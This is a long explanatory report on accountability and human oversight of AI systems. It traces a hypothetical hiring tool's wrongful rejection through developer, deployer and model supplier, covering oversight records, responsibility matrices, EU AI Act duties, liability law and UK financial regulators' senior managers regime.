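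From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. More than 30 per cent of the Sensitive Use cases involved agents or other autonomous features. To manage the volume, Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then directs them to the relevant requirements. The totals do not show how often a review changed or stopped a release.

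Microsoft has published only an outline of its current oversight requirements. Under the Deployer Chapter, teams provide guidance for the people who monitor an application, spot anomalies and intervene. Those people receive training, and there must be a way to override or halt the system. Teams also document the remaining risks and their reasons for going ahead. Much of this resembles Goal A5, but it applies to software that Microsoft buys. For software that Microsoft builds, the report describes approval steps for sensitive actions, logs, and controls for blocking agents. Microsoft does not appear to have published the text of the new Standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether its developers must still test overseers in realistic conditions before release.

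In one of the report's own cases, Microsoft's human resources staff use its Copilot assistant to draft replies to employees' questions, and advisers "remain responsible for reviewing and finalizing responses". The team handled 20 per cent more cases with the tool, and 72 per cent of advisers used it each month. Microsoft doesn't report how many faulty drafts the advisers catch. The team may be handling more cases because drafting is faster or because advisers spend less time checking. An oversight record that included a test result would help show which.

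### IBM's design guidance

IBM's *Accountability*, an undated page of advice for designers and developers, recommends making company policies clear to the team from the start, keeping detailed records of design processes and decisions, and understanding where the responsibility of the company or its software ends. It also advises teams to consider whether newcomers would understand their records.

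Microsoft's 2022 form mainly records what a system is for, whom it could harm and who will oversee it. A design record of the kind IBM recommends would also include how the team reached its decisions. At Firm A, it would show who set the default cut-off and why they assumed three minutes per application. An engineer who joined a year later could then see that the cut-off depended on a staffing estimate, and would know to revisit it if customers had fewer reviewers than expected. But IBM's page does not include a test of whether overseers can do their job. It makes everyone who helps to create an AI system "accountable for considering the system's impact", which is reasonable, but a rejected applicant would still not know whom to ask. The page is general advice, so IBM's internal procedures may well go further.

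The advice about where responsibility ends is helpful if Firm A uses it to tell Employer B exactly which tasks it is leaving to them, but harmful if Firm A then ignores what happens beyond that point. A developer that knows its customers allow 72 seconds per file has a reason to redesign the screen, even if the contract makes customers responsible for staffing.

### The voluntary frameworks

Microsoft organises its risk management around the four functions of NIST's framework: govern, map, measure and manage. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot are certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

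The table paraphrases the most relevant provisions of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). The right-hand column lists some of the headings that NIST matched to them from the final draft of the ISO standard.

| NIST provision | What the organisation does | Matching ISO headings |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1 | Documents roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risks, and makes them clear to staff | 5.3 Roles, responsibilities and authorities; B.3.2 AI roles and responsibilities |
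| GOVERN 3.2 | Has policies that define and differentiate roles in working with and overseeing AI | B.6.1.3 Processes for responsible design and development; B.9.3 Objectives for responsible use |
| GOVERN 6.1 | Has policies for risks that come from other companies | B.10.2 Allocating responsibilities; B.10.3 Suppliers |
| MAP 3.5 | Defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight | B.6.1.3 Processes for responsible design and development; B.6.2.7 Technical documentation; B.8.2 Information for users |

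MAP 3.5 is the most demanding of these provisions because it calls for oversight to be "assessed". Firm A would satisfy GOVERN 2.1 by writing down that two reviewers check the ranking and making sure everyone involved knows this. For MAP 3.5, it would also have to examine whether the checking works. NIST sets no method or pass mark, so either running the two-day trial or having a manager read and approve the procedure might count as an assessment. NIST is revising the framework.

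The ISO headings separate roles inside an organisation, such as Firm A's head of product (clause 5.3 and control B.3.2), from the division of work between an organisation and others, such as Firm A and Employer B (control B.10.2). None of the headings matched to MAP 3.5 mentions human oversight. A firm that follows the standard would have to piece together its oversight arrangements from its design procedures, technical documents and user instructions, and could easily leave them scattered across all three.

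An auditor who certifies a firm against ISO/IEC 42001 examines its management procedures, not the decisions its software makes. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft matched every control in the standard's Annex A to practices it already had. This is a sensible way to prepare for an audit, but it means a certificate can confirm what a company was already doing. Employer B also can't learn from a certificate how many mistakes its reviewers will catch.

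### The responsibility matrix

A responsibility matrix is a table that shows, for each task, who does the work, who answers for it, whom they consult beforehand and whom they inform afterwards. Managers often call it a RACI matrix, from "responsible, accountable, consulted, informed". In this usage, "responsible" means only doing the work. NIST does not prescribe the matrix, but *GOVERN Function*, an unofficial guide to the framework, recommends one. A matrix for the hiring tool might look like this:

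| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the default cut-off | Firm A's engineers | Firm A's head of product | Employer B's reviewers | Employer B's head of recruitment |
| Test whether reviewers catch errors | Firm A's user researchers | Firm A's head of product | Employer B's head of recruitment | Reviewers |
| Check the selected files each day | Reviewers | Employer B's head of recruitment | Firm A's support team | Firm A's engineers |
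| Suspend the tool | Employer B's head of recruitment | Employer B's head of recruitment | Nobody, to avoid delay | Firm A's head of product |
| Repair a defect | Firm A's engineers | Firm A's head of product | The reviewer who found it | Employer B's head of recruitment |

Several people can do a task, and many can be consulted, but each row should name exactly one person or post that answers for it. If the head of product and the head of recruitment both answered for the cut-off, each could assume the other had checked it, like the two overseers in Gaube and colleagues' hiring case. If the two managers disagreed about where to set the cut-off, neither could settle the matter, and each could blame the other after a wrongful rejection.

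Committees can have this problem on a larger scale. The consultancy RockCyber says the most common failure it sees is "a governance committee with nine names on it and no single accountable person". This is one consultant's impression, not a survey, but such a committee could plausibly fail because each member can stay silent and expect the other eight to speak up. NIST's GOVERN 2.3 does not solve the problem, because it makes "executive leadership" responsible for decisions about AI risk, and that could mean a dozen people.

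Two people who both have to answer for a task might check each other's work. Firm A can get this benefit by adding a row for a separate task, "Approve the cut-off before launch". Employer B's head of recruitment could answer for that task, while the head of product still answers for setting the cut-off. If the cut-off turns out to be wrong, the head of product has to explain why Firm A chose it, and the head of recruitment has to explain why Employer B accepted it.

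The rule applies to individual tasks, not to everything an organisation does about AI. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* states that no team is solely responsible for getting the company to adopt responsible AI practices, and names its board, a council of senior leaders, researchers and engineers among the contributors. One person can still answer for each release. However, Firm A can fill in every cell of the matrix without finding out whether the person who answers has the authority, information or time to do so, so it also needs the fuller oversight record.

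### A completed oversight record

The record below is for Employer B's 600 applications a day and uses the results of the two-day trial. Each weak entry could pass a quick review.

| Entry | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ensure that rankings are accurate and fair | Find qualified applicants whom the tool ranked below the cut-off; Employer B accepts some unnecessary interviews in return |
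| Overseers | HR staff | Two recruiters who have practised on files with known errors |
| Task | Verify all rankings | Each day, read the 120 files nearest the cut-off, 60 with alerts and 60 chosen at random from the rest; most of the other 360 go unread |
| Information | Reviewers have access to the dashboard | Reviewers see the score, the reasons for it and the typed application, but not yet scanned documents |
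| Authority | Reviewers may raise concerns | Either reviewer can restore an applicant until 9 a.m. the next day, when rejections go out |
| Time | Reviewers have adequate time | Three minutes per file; six hours a day for each reviewer |
| Test result | Users gave positive feedback | Reviewers restored 40 of 100 wrongly rejected applicants (target: 60) and wrongly changed 15 of 380 correct rankings |
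| Plan for the gap | Reviewers will take extra care | A third recruiter opens every file with a scan, about 30 a day, before any rejection goes out; Firm A adds scans to the screen by 1 March and repeats the test |
| If the tool fails | Contact support | The head of recruitment turns off automatic rejections, which takes ten minutes, and recruiters work from the unranked list |
| Accountable owner | The AI governance committee | Firm A's head of product answers for the tool's errors, including those reviewers miss, can withdraw the tool, and explains disputed rankings within 14 days; Employer B's head of recruitment answers for the reviewers' hours |
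| Updates | Review periodically | Review every six months, and whenever Firm A changes the model or the cut-off, or applications exceed 600 a day |

Most of the weak entries would still look true if the reviewers caught nothing. The strong entries are useful because they can be shown to be false. For example, if the reviewers get only four hours a day, they will read 160 files instead of 240. Anyone who compares the record with the rota can see this, and the head of recruitment has to explain the difference.

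Some strong entries contain bad news, such as that most of the 360 applicants outside the daily selection get no human review and that the tool missed its target. The record also shows that the third recruiter needs about an hour and a half a day to open 30 files. Employer B can then decide whether the tool is still worth buying, a choice that the weak version would hide.

Firm A could not complete the strong version at the start of development. Before its engineers write any code, it can state the purpose, the target of 60 out of 100, the planned time per file and the name of its head of product. Once a prototype exists, it can add the information that reviewers will see, and shortly before release it can add the test result. The reviewers' actual hours have to come from Employer B. Until a detail is available, an honest entry would read "not yet known" and give a date and the name of the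 person who has to find out.

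## Dividing responsibility between the developer and the organisation using the system

A complete oversight record needs facts from both the developer and the organisation using the system (the deployer). The EU's AI Act also divides the legal duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, between them.

### What the AI Act asks of each firm

| Firm | Duty | Provision | In the hiring case |
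|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Article 14 | Show the reasons for each score; build a working "restore" button |
| Firm A | Write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date | Article 11, Annex IV | Assess which oversight measures the tool needs |
| Firm A | Give deployers instructions that cover the oversight measures | Article 13 | Explain what a low score means and what the tool cannot read |
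| Firm A | Keep an accountability framework for managers and other staff | Article 17(1)(m) | State who sets the cut-off and who repairs defects |
| Employer B | Follow the instructions; assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support | Article 26(1) and (2) | Train the two reviewers and let them restore applicants |
| Employer B | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative | Article 26(4) | Check that the application form collects what the tool can read |
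| Employer B | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use if necessary | Article 26(5) | Stop the tool if it seems to be rejecting a whole group unfairly |
| Employer B | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months; tell people that it is using the system on them | Article 26(6) and (11) | Save the reviewers' decisions; inform applicants |

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out Employer B's duties, but it predates a 2026 amendment to the Act. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026, in which the duties to follow instructions and assign competent overseers are unchanged.

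Firm A writes the technical documentation for regulators, while Employer B gets the instructions. Suppose Firm A's trial shows that reviewers restore only 40 of 100 wrongly rejected applicants. That figure belongs in the technical documentation because Annex IV calls for an assessment of the oversight measures. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe those measures but does not expressly require the results of testing them. Employer B may not otherwise receive the results, so it should ask for them in its contract.

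The Act doesn't set a minimum time per file either. Article 26 leaves Employer B free to organise its own resources but requires it to use the tool as instructed. If the instructions state that one reviewer can check at most 120 files in a six-hour day, an employer that assigns each reviewer 300 will struggle to show that it followed them. Firm A can therefore influence its customers' staffing through the instructions, although it may prefer to omit the limit if it could deter buyers.

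The division can also change. Under Article 25, Employer B takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it.

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

These duties do not apply to recruitment tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to a table by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as Firm A's tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed duties include human oversight and technical documentation.

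One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The relevant standard is prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, the law presumes that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers, so many developers will probably treat it as the working definition of adequate oversight. It was still under development in December 2025, according to the Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA (2025), and in July 2026 the Omnibus still described the preparation of standards as delayed.

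The Omnibus also relaxed a general duty on staff training. Developers and deployers must now take measures that support the development of "AI literacy" among their staff, but no longer have to ensure that staff have enough of it. This change should matter less for Employer B's two reviewers, because Article 26 separately requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training.

An employer cannot take a tool out of the high-risk class just by adding a reviewer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines state this explicitly for cases where the reviewer cannot actually overturn the output.

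### Spain's guideline

AESIA's non-binding guideline states what the developer and the deployer each do for every oversight measure. The most useful measure is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives some wrong outputs. The developer builds the mode so that it works only in test environments. The deployer uses it before the system goes live and during training, then analyses how staff respond. In AESIA's example, an insulin system proposes the wrong dose for the patient, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose.

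If Firm A built such a mode into its tool, Employer B could repeat the pre-launch trial with its own staff and workload after every update.

AESIA asks the deployer to choose how much autonomy the system gets and the developer to build the controls for that choice. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, because harm may be hard to reverse. This is stricter than Baum and Laux's reading of Article 14 and would require Employer B to have five reviewers instead of two. Whichever level the deployer chooses, the system should log both its proposal and the person's final decision. Employer B could then see how often its reviewers disagree with the tool.

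The guideline lists 32 documents that the firms can produce. The developer writes 20, the deployer writes 11, and they share one on biometric identification. The list includes a manual for the forced-error mode but no report on how staff performed in it, so the firms could produce all 32 without recording whether the reviewers catch errors.

AESIA is also inconsistent about who is ultimately responsible. Its introduction gives final responsibility to the people in charge at both the developer and the deployer, but its discussion of automation bias gives it to the people who interact with the system, because they evaluate the output and make the decision. If Employer B copied the second version into its oversight record, the two reviewers would again be answerable for errors they had little chance of catching.

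The guideline is more helpful on explanations. In another example, a system proposes how much social aid a family should get, and it must be able to produce an explanation for a rejected family of what would have to change for the family to qualify. A similar message to the nurse might be "You would have been shortlisted if the tool had found a nursing licence." She would see the mistake immediately, because she had uploaded one.

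### Who can reduce automation bias?

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the developer must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, while Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this division of duties does not match the causes of the bias. The developer controls the interface and the instructions, but research also links automation bias to tiredness, workload, training and the social environment, which depend much more on the deployer.

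Firm A could minimally meet the duty by putting "Do not rely too heavily on this score" on every screen. A reviewer who opens 300 files a day would soon stop noticing the warning. Giving her fewer files would probably help more, even though it would not make her more aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act is too narrow because it requires awareness of the bias and not a reduction in it.

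They propose reading the two articles together. Employer B owes its overseers "necessary competence, training and authority" and support, and on this reading that would include help with automation bias, to the extent that Employer B controls its causes. They consider this reading plausible, but the Act does not state it. They also want the technical standards to refer to the latest research, so that firms have to keep up with what works.

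Even a clear duty would be difficult to enforce. If a reviewer misses a licence, she may have deferred to the tool or simply misread the file, and a court couldn't tell which from one decision. Proving bias usually requires many decisions, and repeating them as an experiment after a complaint would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine training materials and the times at which reviewers made their decisions. An expert could learn little from a log that recorded only approvals, but one that also recorded times could show that a reviewer had approved 50 files in a row in under ten seconds each.

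The duty could also lead a developer to encourage overseers to reject the system's output too often, if the developer worries about fines for automation bias but not about overseers rejecting correct output. Firm A's legal risk would fall, but the extra errors would harm Employer B, and some qualified applicants would lose their places.

Employer B has a further problem under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an automated score had been decisive, even if a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that both firms could fulfil their AI Act duties and still produce what the GDPR counts as an automated decision. The risk is probably greatest for the 360 applicants a day outside the reviewers' selection,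 since most of them get a decision without anyone opening their file.

### Why the firm with the duty may lack the evidence

Employer B deals with Firm A, but it may know nothing about the company whose language model Firm A uses, or that company's data suppliers. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what a firm can see along its supply chain the "accountability horizon". Outsiders cannot easily see past it either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations, so it leaves out private deals.

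Engineers may also feel that problems outside their own component are not theirs to solve. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. The engineers often thought that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were beyond their power, ability or responsibility to answer, and left them to the previous or next person in the chain. Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, but it is understandable. Firm A's engineer could reasonably think that whoever designs the application form should deal with scanned licences, while Employer B's web team could think that the software should be able to read them.

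#### When each part looks fine

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulation on hiring systems and describes three connected problems: nobody can assess the components separately, nobody can tell which one caused a bad result, and the party that must fix the result may not control the component that needs fixing.

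Suppose the nurse would have scored 85 points if the tool had read her licence. The tool deducts 50 points for a missing licence, which leaves her with 35, below the cut-off of 60. The text reader works on nearly all applications, the deduction makes sense for a nursing post, and the cut-off produces a shortlist of the right length. Each part looks fine when tested separately, but a better text reader or a deduction of 20 points would have kept her above the cut-off. Employer B can change the cut-off but cannot repair the text reader, while Firm A can repair it but may never learn that Employer B rejected her.

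Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. This seems too strong for the nurse's case, where an engineer from each firm could probably find the fault in an afternoon by comparing logs. But neither firm has to arrange such a meeting, and both may want to keep their settings secret. The argument is more convincing for a bias that a model has learned from millions of documents.

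New York City's Local Law 144 illustrates the risk of putting the whole duty on one party. It requires employers to commission annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but vendors can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research finding that only 5 per cent of employers posted the required reports.

#### What the model supplier has to share

Firm A has a similar problem with its own supplier. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with software developers and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They turned the Act's requirements into 488 questions for the developer of a recruitment tool built on another company's general-purpose model, then considered which questions the developer would struggle to answer.

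The Act entitles such a developer only to high-level information about the model, how the supplier built it and where the data came from. Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities get the detailed version, which includes the reasons for the supplier's main design choices. Firm A is still responsible for showing that its finished tool complies. A voluntary code of practice for model suppliers largely keeps this split.

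Article 25(4) requires Firm A and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that Firm A needs. A small developer may have little bargaining power with a large model company. The AI Office is supposed to recommend voluntary contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues found in November 2026 that it had not yet published any.

Firm A can produce some of the evidence itself. Punzi and colleagues suggest removing particular details from a CV to see how the score changes. Firm A could submit 200 pairs of applications with the same content, one typed and one with scanned certificates, and compare the scores. This would reveal the nurse's problem without the supplier disclosing anything. Firm A would still not know why the model marks down career breaks, or that the supplier plans to change the model next month.

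#### Logs and explanations

Accurate records can still leave out too much. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. A system that a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. If the nurse complains six months later, Employer B may still have her application and score but be unable to tell which version of the tool produced the score.

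Explanations also become less faithful as AI supply chains get longer and wider, as Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically and in experiments in *AI Supply Chains*. In one of their example chains, one program recognises text in images, a second extracts the relevant text, a third predicts the candidate's quality, and a hiring tool uses the prediction. If the first program fails, the third can report "no licence found" as the reason for a low score. Employer B would then give the nurse an accurate explanation of her score that wrongly implies she has no licence.

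### How liability changes the incentive to keep records

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. As Bauer notes, courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker can try to disprove these presumptions.

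The Directive gives companies reasons both to keep records and to avoid keeping them. A company that tested its product carefully can use its records to rebut a presumption, but one that knew about a defect may have to disclose records that prove it. The Directive weakens the incentive to avoid keeping records by letting courts presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a missing log could lead a court to presume a defect.

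The nurse could not use the Directive to claim for her lost interview. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination on its own. A patient harmed by an insulin system would have a better case. In February 2025, the Commission also dropped from its work programme a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made other claims involving AI easier to prove. The nurse would have to rely on employment, discrimination or data protection law.

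#### Blaming the AI in California

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The law rules out one form of what Nissenbaum called blaming the computer.

Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. A defendant could therefore use Matthias's point about unpredictable machines to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The rule also gives each firm a reason to record what it told the other. Firm A would want a dated warning that its tool reads only typed text, and Employer B would want a dated email showing that it told Firm A about its new upload button.

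#### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose recruitment software many employers use, and got none of them. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions. The case concerns whether a rejected applicant can sue the company that supplied the software.

In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. The court found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional role, screening out applicants, to Workday's software. In May 2025 it allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

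If other courts follow this reasoning, Firm A can't rely on a contract which states that "the customer makes every decision", because what the tool does would matter more. An oversight record showing that most of the 360 applications a day go unread would help a claimant prove that Employer B had delegated those rejections. Firm A might respond by making the record vaguer, but it could also reduce the delegation, for instance by not letting the tool send rejections automatically.

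#### Paying when oversight fails

Bauer argues that until late 2027, contracts will largely determine whether human oversight is real. A developer could promise to pay its customer if the oversight fails, which would be an expensive promise for a firm that knew its oversight was weak. In Bauer's model, the payment must be at least the customer's loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If the customer loses €10,000 and has a 50 per cent chance of proving the failure, the payment must be €20,000 for the customer to break even on average. If better logs raise the chance to 80 per cent, €12,500 is enough.

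Courts may refuse to enforce a promised payment far above the actual loss, so good records also make the promise more likely to be enforced. This is a theoretical argument by the head of a compliance firm, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the legal interest on which the larger payments depend. Still, it gives Firm A a reason to improve its logs that does not depend on a regulator.

### One rejection, traced through three firms

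Suppose the nurse applies in 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties cover recruitment tools. Firm A has built its tool on another company's language model, and nobody has connected the scanned licences with the low scores. The last column of the table lists the party that must explain or correct each step, though that party is not necessarily to blame.

| Step | Who knew? | Who could act? | Who must answer? |
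|---|---|---|---|
| The model supplier licenses a model that reads only text | The supplier, and Firm A from the documentation | Firm A could add software that reads scans or choose another model | The supplier answers to Firm A for the accuracy of its documentation |
| Firm A's tool skips attachments and reports "no licence found" | The engineer, whose specification assumed typed qualifications | Firm A could display "attachment not read" instead | Firm A answers to the regulator and Employer B |
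| Employer B adds an upload button to its application form | Its web team knew about the uploads but not about the tool's limits | Employer B could also require applicants to type in their licence details | Employer B answers for the input data it controls |
| Firm A's support team notices the button | The team knew about the uploads but assumed that the tool could read them | The team could ask the engineer | Firm A answers for monitoring its product after sale |
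| The nurse's file is not among the 240 that reviewers read that day | Neither reviewer | Employer B could add files with attachments to the selection | The head of recruitment answers for the selection and the reviewers' hours |
| The rejection goes out at 9 a.m. | The nurse knows that she uploaded her licence | Employer B could reopen her application | Employer B answers to the nurse |

The support team was best placed to connect what Firm A's engineer knew with what Employer B's web team knew, but nobody had given it that task. One entry in an oversight record could make that connection, such as "Employer B tells Firm A before changing the application form, and Firm A's engineers reply within five days."

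How the law divides responsibility between Firm A and Employer B may depend on whether Firm A's instructions said that the tool reads only typed text. If they did, Employer B did not use the tool as instructed when it let applicants upload scans. If they did not, Firm A probably failed to explain a known limitation, and Employer B had no obvious reason to suspect one. The model supplier is the least responsible as long as its documentation was accurate. It would be more responsible if it had changed the model without warning and the new version ignored part of each application, but Firm A could prove this only if it had logged the model version.

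The two reviewers have nothing to answer for, because they never saw the file and did not choose which files to read.

The nurse can ask Employer B for an explanation, since Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to one. Employer B sees a score of 35 and the words "no licence found". It needs Firm A's help to find out what happened, and Firm A may need its supplier's. If Firm A takes the full 14 days that the oversight record allows for explaining a disputed ranking, Employer B may have filled the post by then.

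The firms therefore shouldn't wait for the explanation before they act. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish stopping a harm from correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Employer B can stop the harm the same day by holding back rejections for anyone who uploaded a document, and correct it by having a recruiter read the nurse's licence, which takes three minutes. Compensation may have to wait until the firms or a court settles who was at fault. Prevention is mainly up to Firm A, which has to make the tool read scans or show clearly that it has not read them.

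## Naming one accountable person

Tracing the nurse's rejection produced a different answer for almost every step. Each answer may be correct, but she would have to question half a dozen people to get a full explanation. An accountable owner, who is responsible for the system's outcomes and can order it changed or stopped, spares her this. Firm A and Employer B each need one, because neither can give orders inside the other company.

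Organisations can easily name the wrong person. Employer B's reviewers are overseers who can restore an applicant but cannot withdraw the tool. Firm A's project manager has to finish the tool on time and within budget, and usually moves on after launch, when complaints begin to arrive. Ethics committees can give good advice, and some can block a release, but their members decide as a group, so no member has to explain the decision alone. Firm A can keep all these roles and still have its head of product answer for the result.

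### Authority, information and consequences

Suppose the trial of Employer B's reviewers ends on a Thursday. They have caught 40 of 100 wrongful rejections, against a target of 60, and Firm A's sales director has promised delivery on Monday. The head of product is accountable in practice if she can postpone the release herself. If she has to persuade the sales director, he is the accountable owner and the oversight record should name him.

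Most chief executives will want to keep the power to overrule the head of product. This is workable as long as the chief executive has to give reasons in writing and then answers for the release. Otherwise the head of product could later be blamed for a release she had opposed.

She also needs the trial result before Monday, preferably from someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch. After the launch she needs Employer B's figures on restored applicants and a warning whenever the model supplier changes something. The record should list what she is sent automatically, because an owner who has to ask for bad news can avoid hearing it.

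Finally, she has to face a consequence if she ignores the result, such as losing her bonus or her post. The consequence should depend on how she made the decision. If Firm A punished every bad outcome equally, an owner who tested carefully and was unlucky would be treated the same as one who never read the report.

### Senior managers in UK finance

UK financial regulation has the most developed rules of this kind. Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold senior bankers personally accountable for failures that involved many people. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other regulated financial firms since 2019. It is enforced by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the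 Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business they answer for. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds in a 2026 article on the regime and AI that a separate conduct code requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their business under effective control. Where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, they must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

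The regulator has to show that the manager fell short. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect. A failure in a manager's area therefore starts an investigation but does not prove the manager's guilt.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts properly. The PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier, and had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. Employer B's head of recruitment could make the same mistake by accepting Firm A's claim that "recruiters catch most errors" without asking for the trial result.

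### Who owns AI in a bank?

A bank's AI tool could fall within several statements of responsibilities. The chief operations officer normally answers for technology, and the chief risk officer for the bank's risk controls. The head of lending answers for credit decisions, whether or not software makes them. Addleshaw Goddard think a business head would be unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk.

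The FCA has consulted on three ways to make this clearer, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. It could make AI a prescribed responsibility that a firm must give to a senior manager, add AI to the statements of existing managers, or explain how the "reasonable steps" duty applies to AI. Both regulators told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that they saw no need for a separate senior post for AI. Firms had mostly taken a similar view earlier, when they said that existing governance structures and the senior managers' rules were sufficient, according to the Bank of England's *FS2/23*, a summary of responses to a 2022 discussion paper. Firms had an interest in avoiding another rule, but they may still have been right.

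The best reason to appoint a separate head of AI is that one person would see every tool at once. If lending, claims and complaints all use the same supplier's model, one change by the supplier could cause errors in all three departments, and each department head might treat it as a local problem. But the head of AI would have to answer for loans without running the lending business, and the head of lending could start to think of bad credit decisions as somebody else's concern.

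The regulators' position therefore makes sense for what happens to customers, but it works less well for shared components. A bank could have the head of lending answer for the lending tool's decisions and the chief operations officer answer for the shared model, including for telling every department when it changes. This would apply the responsibility matrix's rule of one name for each task to the whole company.

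### The Treasury Committee's complaint

Because the regulators prefer to rely on existing rules, managers have to work out what those rules require. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*, the Treasury Committee concluded in a report published on 20 January 2026 that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI, which more than 75 per cent of UK financial firms were using. HFW's *AI in financial services* quotes the committee's finding that the current approach gave firms "little practical clarity" about how the rules applied. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers should have before they rely on an AI tool.

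The FCA's David Geale told the committee that individuals were "on the hook" for harm from AI, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*. So managers knew they could be punished, but not what would count as doing enough. The committee heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools. It also seems to have heard that fear of personal liability was discouraging firms from adopting AI in some areas.

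HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* raises the more specific question of whether a senior manager can decide on a tool after learning its general premise and features, or needs to understand its more complex workings. She needs to know the facts that bear on her decision, and technical depth is a poor guide to which facts those are. In the hiring case, the head of product probably doesn't need to know how the language model represents a word, but she does need to know that the tool cannot read scans, because that would change her decision.

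The Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". Her letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, lists the Bank's principles for managing model risk, its industry roundtables and its regular survey of AI use. It does not deal with the personal duties of senior managers, which the committee had asked the FCA to address.

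### The guidance since then

The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 with examples of good and poor practice but no new rules. The examples cover consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running). Latham & Watkins, in *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (LawFuel, 2026), expect closer scrutiny from supervisors and advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to produce evidence.

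*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) relays a media alert saying that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that more than 200 companies had failings and that lawyers expect enforcement. Both summaries come from outside the regulator, and a "failing" could be anything from a missing date to a tool nobody monitors.

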